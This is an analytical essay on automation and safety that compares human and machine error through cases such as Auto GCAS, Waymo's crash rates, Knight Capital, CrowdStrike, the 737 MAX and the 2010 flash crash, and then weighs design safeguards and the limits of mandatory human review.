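Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the company's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. In one training flight a student passed out, and the system had begun to pull the aircraft up by the time he regained consciousness.

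Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, and experts can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

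The total for the F-16 is at least plausible. By July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory had counted ten aircraft saved among the F-16s that carried the system, or fewer than two a year. In the earlier period, the whole F-16 fleet had between two and three ground collisions a year. A fighter expert at the laboratory says the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 models that carry it.

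This may be the best example of software doing what people can't, since an unconscious pilot can't prevent a crash. Another person can occasionally help. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot passed out in December 2025 and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before repeated radio calls from a colleague in another aircraft woke him. The rescue depended on a watchful colleague and plenty of altitude.

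Preventing crashes into the ground also suits automation because the terrain doesn't move, the software acts only in the last moments before a crash, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. But a former Taiwanese instructor quoted by NOWnews warns that the system can't act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

### Driverless cars

Driving offers much more data. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rate for each with a human rate derived from crash records. Waymo's largest improvement over human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

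*Rise of the machines* (2026) is a more independent comparison, led by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Operators must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in driverless operation. Waymo (2026) has also published newer figures in a blog post.

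| | Kusano and colleagues | *Rise of the machines* | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | Waymo researchers | IIHS | Waymo |
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | About 50 million | Over 170 million |
| Outcome | Intersection crashes with a reported injury | Crashes worth reporting to police | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries |
| Human benchmark | Crash records | Police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same places | Human drivers in the same conditions |
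| Waymo's rate | 96% lower | 68% lower | 92% lower |

Smart Cities Dive reports that the IIHS study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, according to Collision Repair Mag. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, but Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average roughly two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure means very little. The comparison also excluded freeways.

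Some of the measurement problems make Waymo look safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the federal crash reports, which include descriptions that the operators write. Among crashes where another field of the report named a police agency, the model classified 46% as not worth reporting to the police, because the description mentioned neither the police nor anything else that would have changed the classification. If IIHS had missed the same share of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true number would be about 119 instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would be about 2.4 per million miles, still around 40% below the human rate.

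Human drivers' crashes are also undercounted, which biases the comparison against Waymo. CBT News cites an IIHS estimate that people fail to report half of all property-damage crashes and a third of injury crashes. IIHS compared the crashes Waymo should have reported with the crashes people did report, so the true human crash rate should be higher than the one in the comparison.

Comparisons based on injuries have a different problem, which is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. Jang found the car empty in about half of all driverless crashes, and estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often somebody is injured. The reduction in injuries is real, but that part of it is not evidence of better driving.

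Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police or federal reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than for drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap.

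The pattern of crashes also suggests that the cars drive better, not just that their reports look better. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Among human drivers the two are equally common. So there is strong evidence that Waymo's software does better than the average driver at avoiding ordinary crashes on city streets. The evidence about deaths is weaker, because American drivers kill somebody only about once in 80 million miles.

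### The 94% figure

Advocates of automation have often argued that drivers cause 94% of crashes, so automation could prevent nearly all of them. Xiao and colleagues trace the 94% figure to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and show how others turned it into the claim that human error causes 94% of serious accidents.

The agency had sent investigators to thousands of crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each, they recorded a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases, but the agency cautioned that this was not a finding of cause or blame. If a driver brakes too late on an unlit, icy bend, the late braking is the critical reason, even though better lighting or a gritted road might also have prevented the crash.

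Software would also not avoid every error that drivers make. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) examined crashes from the same survey in *What Humanlike Errors Do Autonomous Vehicles Need to Avoid to Maximize Safety?* Only about a third resulted purely from a driver failing to perceive a hazard or being incapacitated, for example by drink or sleep. Many of the rest involved decisions such as driving too fast for the conditions. A driverless car avoids those crashes only if its designers trade some speed and convenience for safety.

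Software also makes its own errors. Suppose driverless cars prevented the 94 of every 100 crashes that investigators attribute to drivers, but caused 26 new ones. The total would fall from 100 to 32, matching the 68% reduction that IIHS measured. No one could predict that result from the 94% figure alone, because it covers only crashes that happened, not those that drivers avoided, some of which a machine might have had.

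The same mistake is easy to make in other industries. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure causes 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. When people carry out the last step, they will usually make the last error. Xiao and colleagues add that the label "human error" tends to hide underlying causes, as it would have at Three Mile Island if investigators had looked no further than the operators.

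### Wiener's objection

Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews and cockpit automation, summed up the main objection to this case: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors."

An accident in December 1995 shows what he meant. The crew of an American Airlines flight approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their charts marked with the letter R. They typed R into the flight computer and accepted the first beacon on its list, which was Romeo, near Bogotá. The autopilot began a wide turn towards it. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 159 of the 163 people on board died. The computer held the wrong course more precisely than a pilot would have.

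Wiener's remark is about the size of the errors that remain, so a low error rate doesn't answer it. In a driverless fleet, an error can also become large through repetition, because one engineer's mistake can affect every car, whereas one driver's mistake usually affects one.

Waymo's recalls show on a small scale how one software error can repeat across cars. In December 2023 a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same truck. Waymo updated the software on 444 cars because it had mispredicted how the truck would move. Two human drivers might both have misjudged the truck, but they would not have shared the same faulty prediction. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. Officials in Austin had reported further violations after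 the company's first attempted fix.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked streets. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo's statement that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that "a concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog. Some stalled taxis blocked others, so employees could not always clear them one at a time.

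A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help every 100 minutes, which makes 8 requests a minute, and that the remote staff can answer 20. Then a power cut makes every moving car ask once every 10 minutes. The staff can now keep up with only 200 moving cars, so the other 600 stand still waiting for help, even though each car is behaving cautiously.

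Human oversight was the bottleneck when Waymo's cars stalled during a power cut. Supporters of automation can argue that cars needing fewer confirmations would have kept moving. Waymo partly took that view, and Smart Cities Dive reports that it sent out an update to give the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Either way, people driving ordinary cars did not have to wait for answers from one small team.

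The stalled cars mainly caused traffic jams, because stopping is usually safe. Stopping would be less safe in a disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stalled taxis blocking roads after an earthquake or during a fire.

Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At the crash rates IIHS measured, they would have about 11 fewer crashes a week than human drivers, or nearly 580 fewer a year. If the fleet has about 3,000 cars, a fleet-wide fault once a year would have to make almost one car in five crash to cancel that safety gain, assuming the crashes are equally severe. Neither the recalls nor the power cut caused anywhere near that many crashes.

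The number of crashes prevented each year and the number of cars exposed to a fault grow together, so the proportion between them stays the same as the fleet grows. But a larger fleet can do more harm in one day. If a fifth of 3,000 taxis crashed, the company might not survive, but the cities' hospitals could probably cope. If the same software drove 100 million cars, the same fault would cause 20 million crashes in a day. Over many years the country might still average fewer crashes than with human drivers, but no hospital system could treat that many casualties at once.

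## The case that system design decides whether one error becomes a catastrophe

A software fault can crash 20 million cars in a day only if it is in all 100 million cars at once. If the company had sent the faulty update to 10,000 cars first and a fifth of those had crashed, it could have stopped after about 2,000 crashes. That would still be terrible, but a large country's hospitals could treat the casualties. The same fault would do less harm because it could reach fewer cars before somebody stopped it. People who emphasize system design think such differences in reach matter more than whether a person or a machine made the error.

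### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed the best-known version of this view after the presidential commission on Three Mile Island asked him to study the accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents whoever runs them, because their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure can spread before anyone can stop it.

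*Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't see or quickly understand. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading indicator light and steam in an unexpected place together hid the loss of water from the operators. Complexity makes it likely that small faults will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw. A second property, tight coupling, lets the combination spread before anybody has worked out what is happening.

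Perrow placed systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post offices, most factories | Dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, nuclear weapons |

A university is complicated and often confused, but an error in one department can wait a few days to be corrected. A dam can fail quickly, but engineers know most of the ways it can fail. When a system is both complicated and quick to fail, errors can't wait, and engineers don't know most of the ways it can fail.

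Perrow thought that better management could not fully solve the problem, because complex interactions and tight coupling require opposite things of an organisation. When faults are unforeseen, people close to the equipment need the freedom to investigate and improvise. When a system is tightly coupled, staff need to carry out a fixed procedure at once. He doubted that an organisation could train the same people to do both. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they followed from the design, but he expected them to be rare. His advice depended on how much harm an accident could do and what the alternatives would cost. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons but kept aircraft and chemical plants and made them safer.

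Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that it also covers very few real accidents. Perrow himself came to blame most of the famous disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, on ordinary management failures.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, worked with Roberts on the same subject.

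Researchers spent long periods on American aircraft carriers, where a crew with an average age of about twenty lands jets a minute or so apart on a deck crowded with fuel and weapons. In routine work the crew followed a strict hierarchy. When the pace rose, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. People talked constantly over several channels while others listened for mistakes. Weick tells of a sailor who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The commander sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day he praised the sailor at a ceremony.

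The Berkeley group saw something similar in air traffic control. When a controller's traffic built up, colleagues gathered behind the chair, watched the screen and quietly pointed out conflicts. The Zurich controller had no colleagues helping him this way on the night of the Überlingen collision.

These observations are a good reply to Perrow's claim about organisations, because the carrier crews did switch between obedience and improvisation. They are weaker evidence that any dangerous system can become safe this way. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others with the same habits had failed. Carriers also learned from disasters, such as the 1967 fire on the USS Forrestal, which killed 134 people, and no country could learn to handle nuclear launches that way. Both systems also had some slack, since a pilot who misses the deck can go round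 again and controllers can keep aircraft on the ground.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces, which had money, discipline, many backups and leaders who cared a great deal about avoiding an accident. If the high-reliability school was right, the forces' records should show few dangerous errors and signs that the forces had learned from those that occurred.

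Sagan found a long series of close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. They were starting down the runway when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop. Three days later, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba that would land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD could be sure the report was false only when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

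Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also argued that extra safeguards sometimes created new dangers, and that the military had reasons to play down its errors, which made it harder to learn from them.

A defender of the high-reliability school can answer that people did stop the aircraft at Volk Field and that no nuclear weapon went off by accident. This is a fair point, since a near miss is evidence both that an error occurred and that something contained it. But the school also expected such organisations to learn, and here the evidence favours Sagan. Test data was mistaken for an attack in October 1962, and a test scenario was mistaken for one at NORAD in November 1979.

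### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A single error can be catastrophic for a firm or for everyone on an aircraft. Four well-documented cases show what other conditions were needed for an error to have that effect.

The trading failure that brought down Knight Capital in one morning began with code the firm no longer used. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a trading function called Power Peg, which split large orders into small ones and stopped when a counter showed that the large order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter without checking whether Power Peg could still stop.

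In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copying the new code to eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending out small orders without registering that it had already filled the large ones. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, but this activated Power Peg on those as well.

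In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The SEC puts the final loss at more than $460 million, slightly above the $440 million Srivastava and Sah use. A group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, and it later merged with a competitor.

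The missed server started the losses, but they grew so large because nothing automatically stopped the trading. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could block an order. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

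On average the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. A working limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders almost at once, and even a limit of $200 million would have stopped them in under 90 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in a live market. The SEC found that the firm had fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

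Srivastava and Sah estimate that halting trading automatically within five minutes and requiring human approval of abnormal orders would have cut Knight's expected loss to about $74 million. They assume that 15% of failures would still get through. A cruder calculation gives a similar figure. If the loss grew evenly, stopping after five minutes instead of 45 would have limited it to about $51 million, and Knight could probably have survived either loss.

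The SEC also thought that a check by a second person could have prevented the event. Knight's case supports both a human check before release and an automatic limit afterwards. It gives little support to relying on people to diagnose a fault while the firm is losing $10 million a minute.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a new feature for detecting attacks. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.

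The missing 21st input caused no problems for months, because every test and every rule that CrowdStrike sent out accepted any value for it, so the program never looked for it. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that needed that value. An automatic checker approved the rule because both relied on the false assumption that there would be 21 inputs, so the check was not independent of the error. When the program tried to read the missing value on customers' computers, Windows crashed.

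CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the rule went out at 04:09 UTC and that the company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget reported that airlines stopped flights and that the outage disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

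The number of machines that crashed depended on how CrowdStrike released its updates. It tested new versions of the program on its own computers, then on a group of early adopters, before offering them to everyone. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But CrowdStrike treated detection rules as data and sent them to everyone at once so that customers could respond quickly to new attacks. About 109,000 machines crashed for each minute that the rule was available.

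Withdrawing the rule protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. The program loads early when Windows starts, so an affected computer could crash again before downloading a correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to repair each computer by hand unless they found a way to automate the work. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

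### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes both crashes. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Indonesian investigators later concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the left sensor. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected this, but five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.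 They countered more than 20 such inputs in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew used the switches that disconnect MCAS but had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that they flipped the switches back shortly before the crash, probably to use the electric motor that could raise the nose. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

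Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that trained pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. In simulator tests, Boeing's engineers moved the tail surface as MCAS would but did not feed in a false sensor reading, so the pilots faced only one problem. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, which made the problem harder to diagnose.

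The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they worked out that the aircraft was lowering its own nose, switched off the motor responsible and landed safely. One of the three crews that faced the fault therefore saved the aircraft, but Boeing's design depended on nearly every crew doing so.

A false reading from one sensor triggered each 737 MAX crash. The error became fatal because the flight-control software, MCAS, did not compare the two sensors and could repeat its command indefinitely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, also blames managers who withheld information and a regulator that supervised Boeing too weakly. It concludes that the crashes "were not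 the result of a singular failure". The design's wide use also mattered, because airlines kept flying other aircraft with the same software for more than four months after the first crash.

### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell faster than ever before and then recovered, all within about half an hour. According to the regulators' official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, were worth $4.1 billion. A program sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

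That instruction made the program sell faster as the market became more disturbed. Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling more. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the 9% rule allowed the program to sell nearly eight times as fast.

By 2:45:28 the contracts had fallen 5.1%, and fewer than 1,050 offers to buy remained, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange then automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied after the pause and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

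Individual shares kept falling. Benzinga's *SEC Report*, which extracts the official findings, notes that many trading firms use their own automatic pauses. A pause protects the firm that uses it but can take a buyer out of the market. With fewer buyers left, automatic sell orders went through at absurd prices, some at a penny or less. More than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

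The exchanges cancelled those trades, and most prices were back to normal by 3:08. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, a paper loss of close to a trillion dollars in share value. It closed about 3% down, having recovered roughly two thirds of the fall that afternoon. Investors whose orders went through at, say, 40% below the earlier price did not get their money back.

People still disagree about the trigger. Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing for the last available contracts. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud. The mutual fund's program ignored the price because someone had instructed it to, not because it malfunctioned.

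### What the cases have in common

| | Trigger | What let it spread | Duration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Technician missed a server | Position limit that could not block orders | 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
| CrowdStrike | Rule needed an input that did not exist | Release to every customer at once | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | 8.5 million computers out of action |
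| 737 MAX | False reading from one sensor | Commands repeated without limit; reliance on a fast response from pilots | About 13 and 6 minutes | 346 lives |
| 6 May 2010 | Large sale with no price limit | Other programs joined the selling or withdrew | 36 minutes | Mostly temporary fall of about 9% |

A rough formula shows how the conditions fit together:

**harm = (1 − r) × min(n × k × t, L)**

The harm from one error depends on how many places it reaches, how much harm it does in each place per minute, and how many minutes pass before it stops. It also depends on how much harm the system allows before something blocks the error, and on what share of the harm people can undo. An error becomes a catastrophe when it reaches many places, acts fast, can't be reversed and meets no limit.

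In the formula, a human overseer can reduce t by noticing the problem sooner and increase r by repairing the damage. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute, so an overseer who stopped the system after ten minutes would have left it with nearly $1.5 billion of them. A working limit of $200 million would have capped the positions at that amount, whether the overseer took ten minutes or an hour.

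The importance of each of the four conditions varies by case. The 2010 flash crash spread widely and quickly but did little lasting harm, because prices could recover and exchanges could cancel trades. Each 737 MAX crash involved only one aircraft, but the harm was irreversible.

People also chose these cases because they ended badly. Every day companies release faulty updates that do no harm, and nobody investigates what contained the errors. So the cases can show that the conditions were enough to turn a small error into a disaster, but not how often such conditions do so.

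### What it would take to harm a whole society

None of these errors came close to harming a whole society beyond its ability to recover, and in each case there were substitutes that the error had not affected. Other trading firms handled the orders that Knight would have taken. Airlines that grounded the 737 MAX flew other aircraft. More than 99% of the world's Windows machines kept working during the July 2024 outage, as did computers running other operating systems.

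A society would be harmed only if the substitutes also failed and stayed out of action for longer than stocks of food, fuel and medicine last. How long they stay out depends heavily on repair capacity. If a technician needs half an hour to repair a crashed computer, 100,000 technicians would need about a week to repair 8.5 million. If the same fault had hit a hundred times as many machines, those technicians would need nearly two years, and many of them would be working without computers, phones or reliable electricity. A fault a hundred times as large could therefore do much more than a hundred times the harm.

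Engineers can usually end a blackout within days if a fault only switches off the power grid, but a fault that destroys equipment could leave cities without power for months, because a large transformer may take a year or more to build. No software error has yet done this on the scale of a country.

A nuclear launch would meet all the conditions in a single act. It would reach many cities within the hour, nobody could reverse it, and the other side would probably retaliate, so the harm would have no obvious limit.

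### Safeguards that don't depend on attention

Some safeguards cap the damage even if nobody notices the error. Each changes one quantity in the formula. A staged release reduces n, a halt cuts t, an order limit sets L and a rollback raises r. Independent sensors can stop the harm from starting.

Trading halts have the longest public record. In May 2010, trading paused under an exchange rule that applies when a cascade of automatic orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. During the pause, people and programs can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The market reached its low when the pause began. This is good evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can say what would have happened without it. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses because they give buyers time to return.

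A halt in one place can push the problem somewhere else. On the same day, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, but orders moved to other exchanges that had not slowed down. The share price reached its low of $39.37 nearly two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the fall did not reach the 10% that the rule then required, according to findings quoted by Benzinga.

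Regulators afterwards added halts for single shares that apply on every exchange, and lowered the threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall. The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Single-share halts have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose components had stopped trading.

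China had a worse experience with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, which helped cause the closure. The rule shut the market twice in its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it.

Limits on orders are simpler, but a firm has to connect them to something that can stop the orders. American rules already required automatic limits when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met them. In May 2022 a trader in Citigroup's London office who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. A hard limit blocked the $255 billion it covered. For the rest, the bank relied on the trader to pay attention to hundreds of warnings, which could be dismissed without reading. That part of the order went through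 to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

A staged release works if the fault becomes apparent while few systems have the update. CrowdStrike's fault crashed computers almost immediately, so sending the rule to 1% of customers first would probably have confined the damage to about 85,000 machines. The company has since begun releasing its rules in stages. Knight had also put its new code on a few servers at a time, beginning on 27 July, but the dangerous function did not run until 1 August, after the rollout had finished, so staging did not expose the fault. For security software, staging also means that customers who receive an update last wait longer for protection against a new attack.

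The same two firms show the limits of rollback, or returning to an earlier version. At CrowdStrike, rollback prevented further crashes but could not reach computers that no longer started. At Knight, the earlier version contained the fault, so restoring it made the losses grow faster. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works in the current system, which Knight had not tested.

Independent sensors would have helped on the 737 MAX. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, switches off if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once each time it activates. American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one, so the aircraft loses MCAS whenever they disagree. With three sensors, the computer can follow the majority.

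A system that relies on the majority of its sensors can fail when most of them are wrong. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, during a test flight, after water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors. The two stuck sensors gave matching readings, so the flight computers rejected the correct one. All seven people on board died, partly because the crew were testing the aircraft's behaviour at low speed without enough altitude to recover.

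These safeguards suit actions that come in many small pieces. A broker can block the next order and an engineer can hold back the next batch of updates, and the harm from those already sent is bearable. Stopping partway helps much less with a launch order, since a single missile could destroy a city. A government can still require confirmation from separate kinds of sensor, and it can arrange its forces so that it can still respond after waiting. The Soviet posture that Podvig describes did this by planning to retaliate after the first explosions, a limit on speed that worked only for a state prepared to be hit first.

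## The case that mandatory human review gives false assurance

Order limits and staged releases work even when nobody is paying attention. Many laws on automated decisions instead let an organisation use a system as long as a person reviews its output or can overrule it. If reviewers seldom catch the system's errors, such a law reassures the public without making anyone much safer.

Ben Green makes this argument in the most detail in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on a specific case when the algorithm gives its output, as when a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to an engineer who monitors a system's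 overall performance, or to an automatic limit.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are serious. Fourteen stress that staff may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that the reviewer can disagree, understands the system and weighs other evidence. These numbers don't show how common each approach is, because Green didn't sample at random. Ten of the fourteen documents on staff discretion concern American risk-scoring tools that he picked because they were controversial.

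### From requirement to reassurance

All three approaches assume that a person who can correct an algorithm will usually do so when it is wrong. Green thinks the evidence contradicts this. A ban on fully automated decisions is the easiest of the three to evade, since an agency can have an employee approve every output without checking it. The US Department of Homeland Security still has such a rule. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, department staff may not rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or refusals of benefits, although a senior official can now waive the department's AI rules where the law allows.

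Giving staff real discretion does not reliably help either. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged the matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool would have released. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Whether a judge is wrong to detain more people depends partly on values, but a different outcome for the same score is hard to defend. Green also cites a contrary study, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

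Green also argues that requiring human review leads people to accept doubtful systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change some sentences, the court should have examined whether it was accurate and fair.

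Regulators also struggle to tell real review from rubber-stamping. Under some guidance, a decision counts as automated if reviewers almost never disagree with the machine. The European Data Protection Supervisor mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the algorithm in 95% of cases. Officers who reviewed every case perfectly would agree with a 95% accurate algorithm 95% of the time, but so would officers who overruled one case in twenty at random.

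Green's evidence that reviewers miss errors is stronger than his evidence that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. He shows that courts and agencies have defended their algorithms by pointing to human review, but not that they would have given up the algorithms without it.

### The moral crumple zone

The argument's last step concerns blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected,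 and a crew with little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft.

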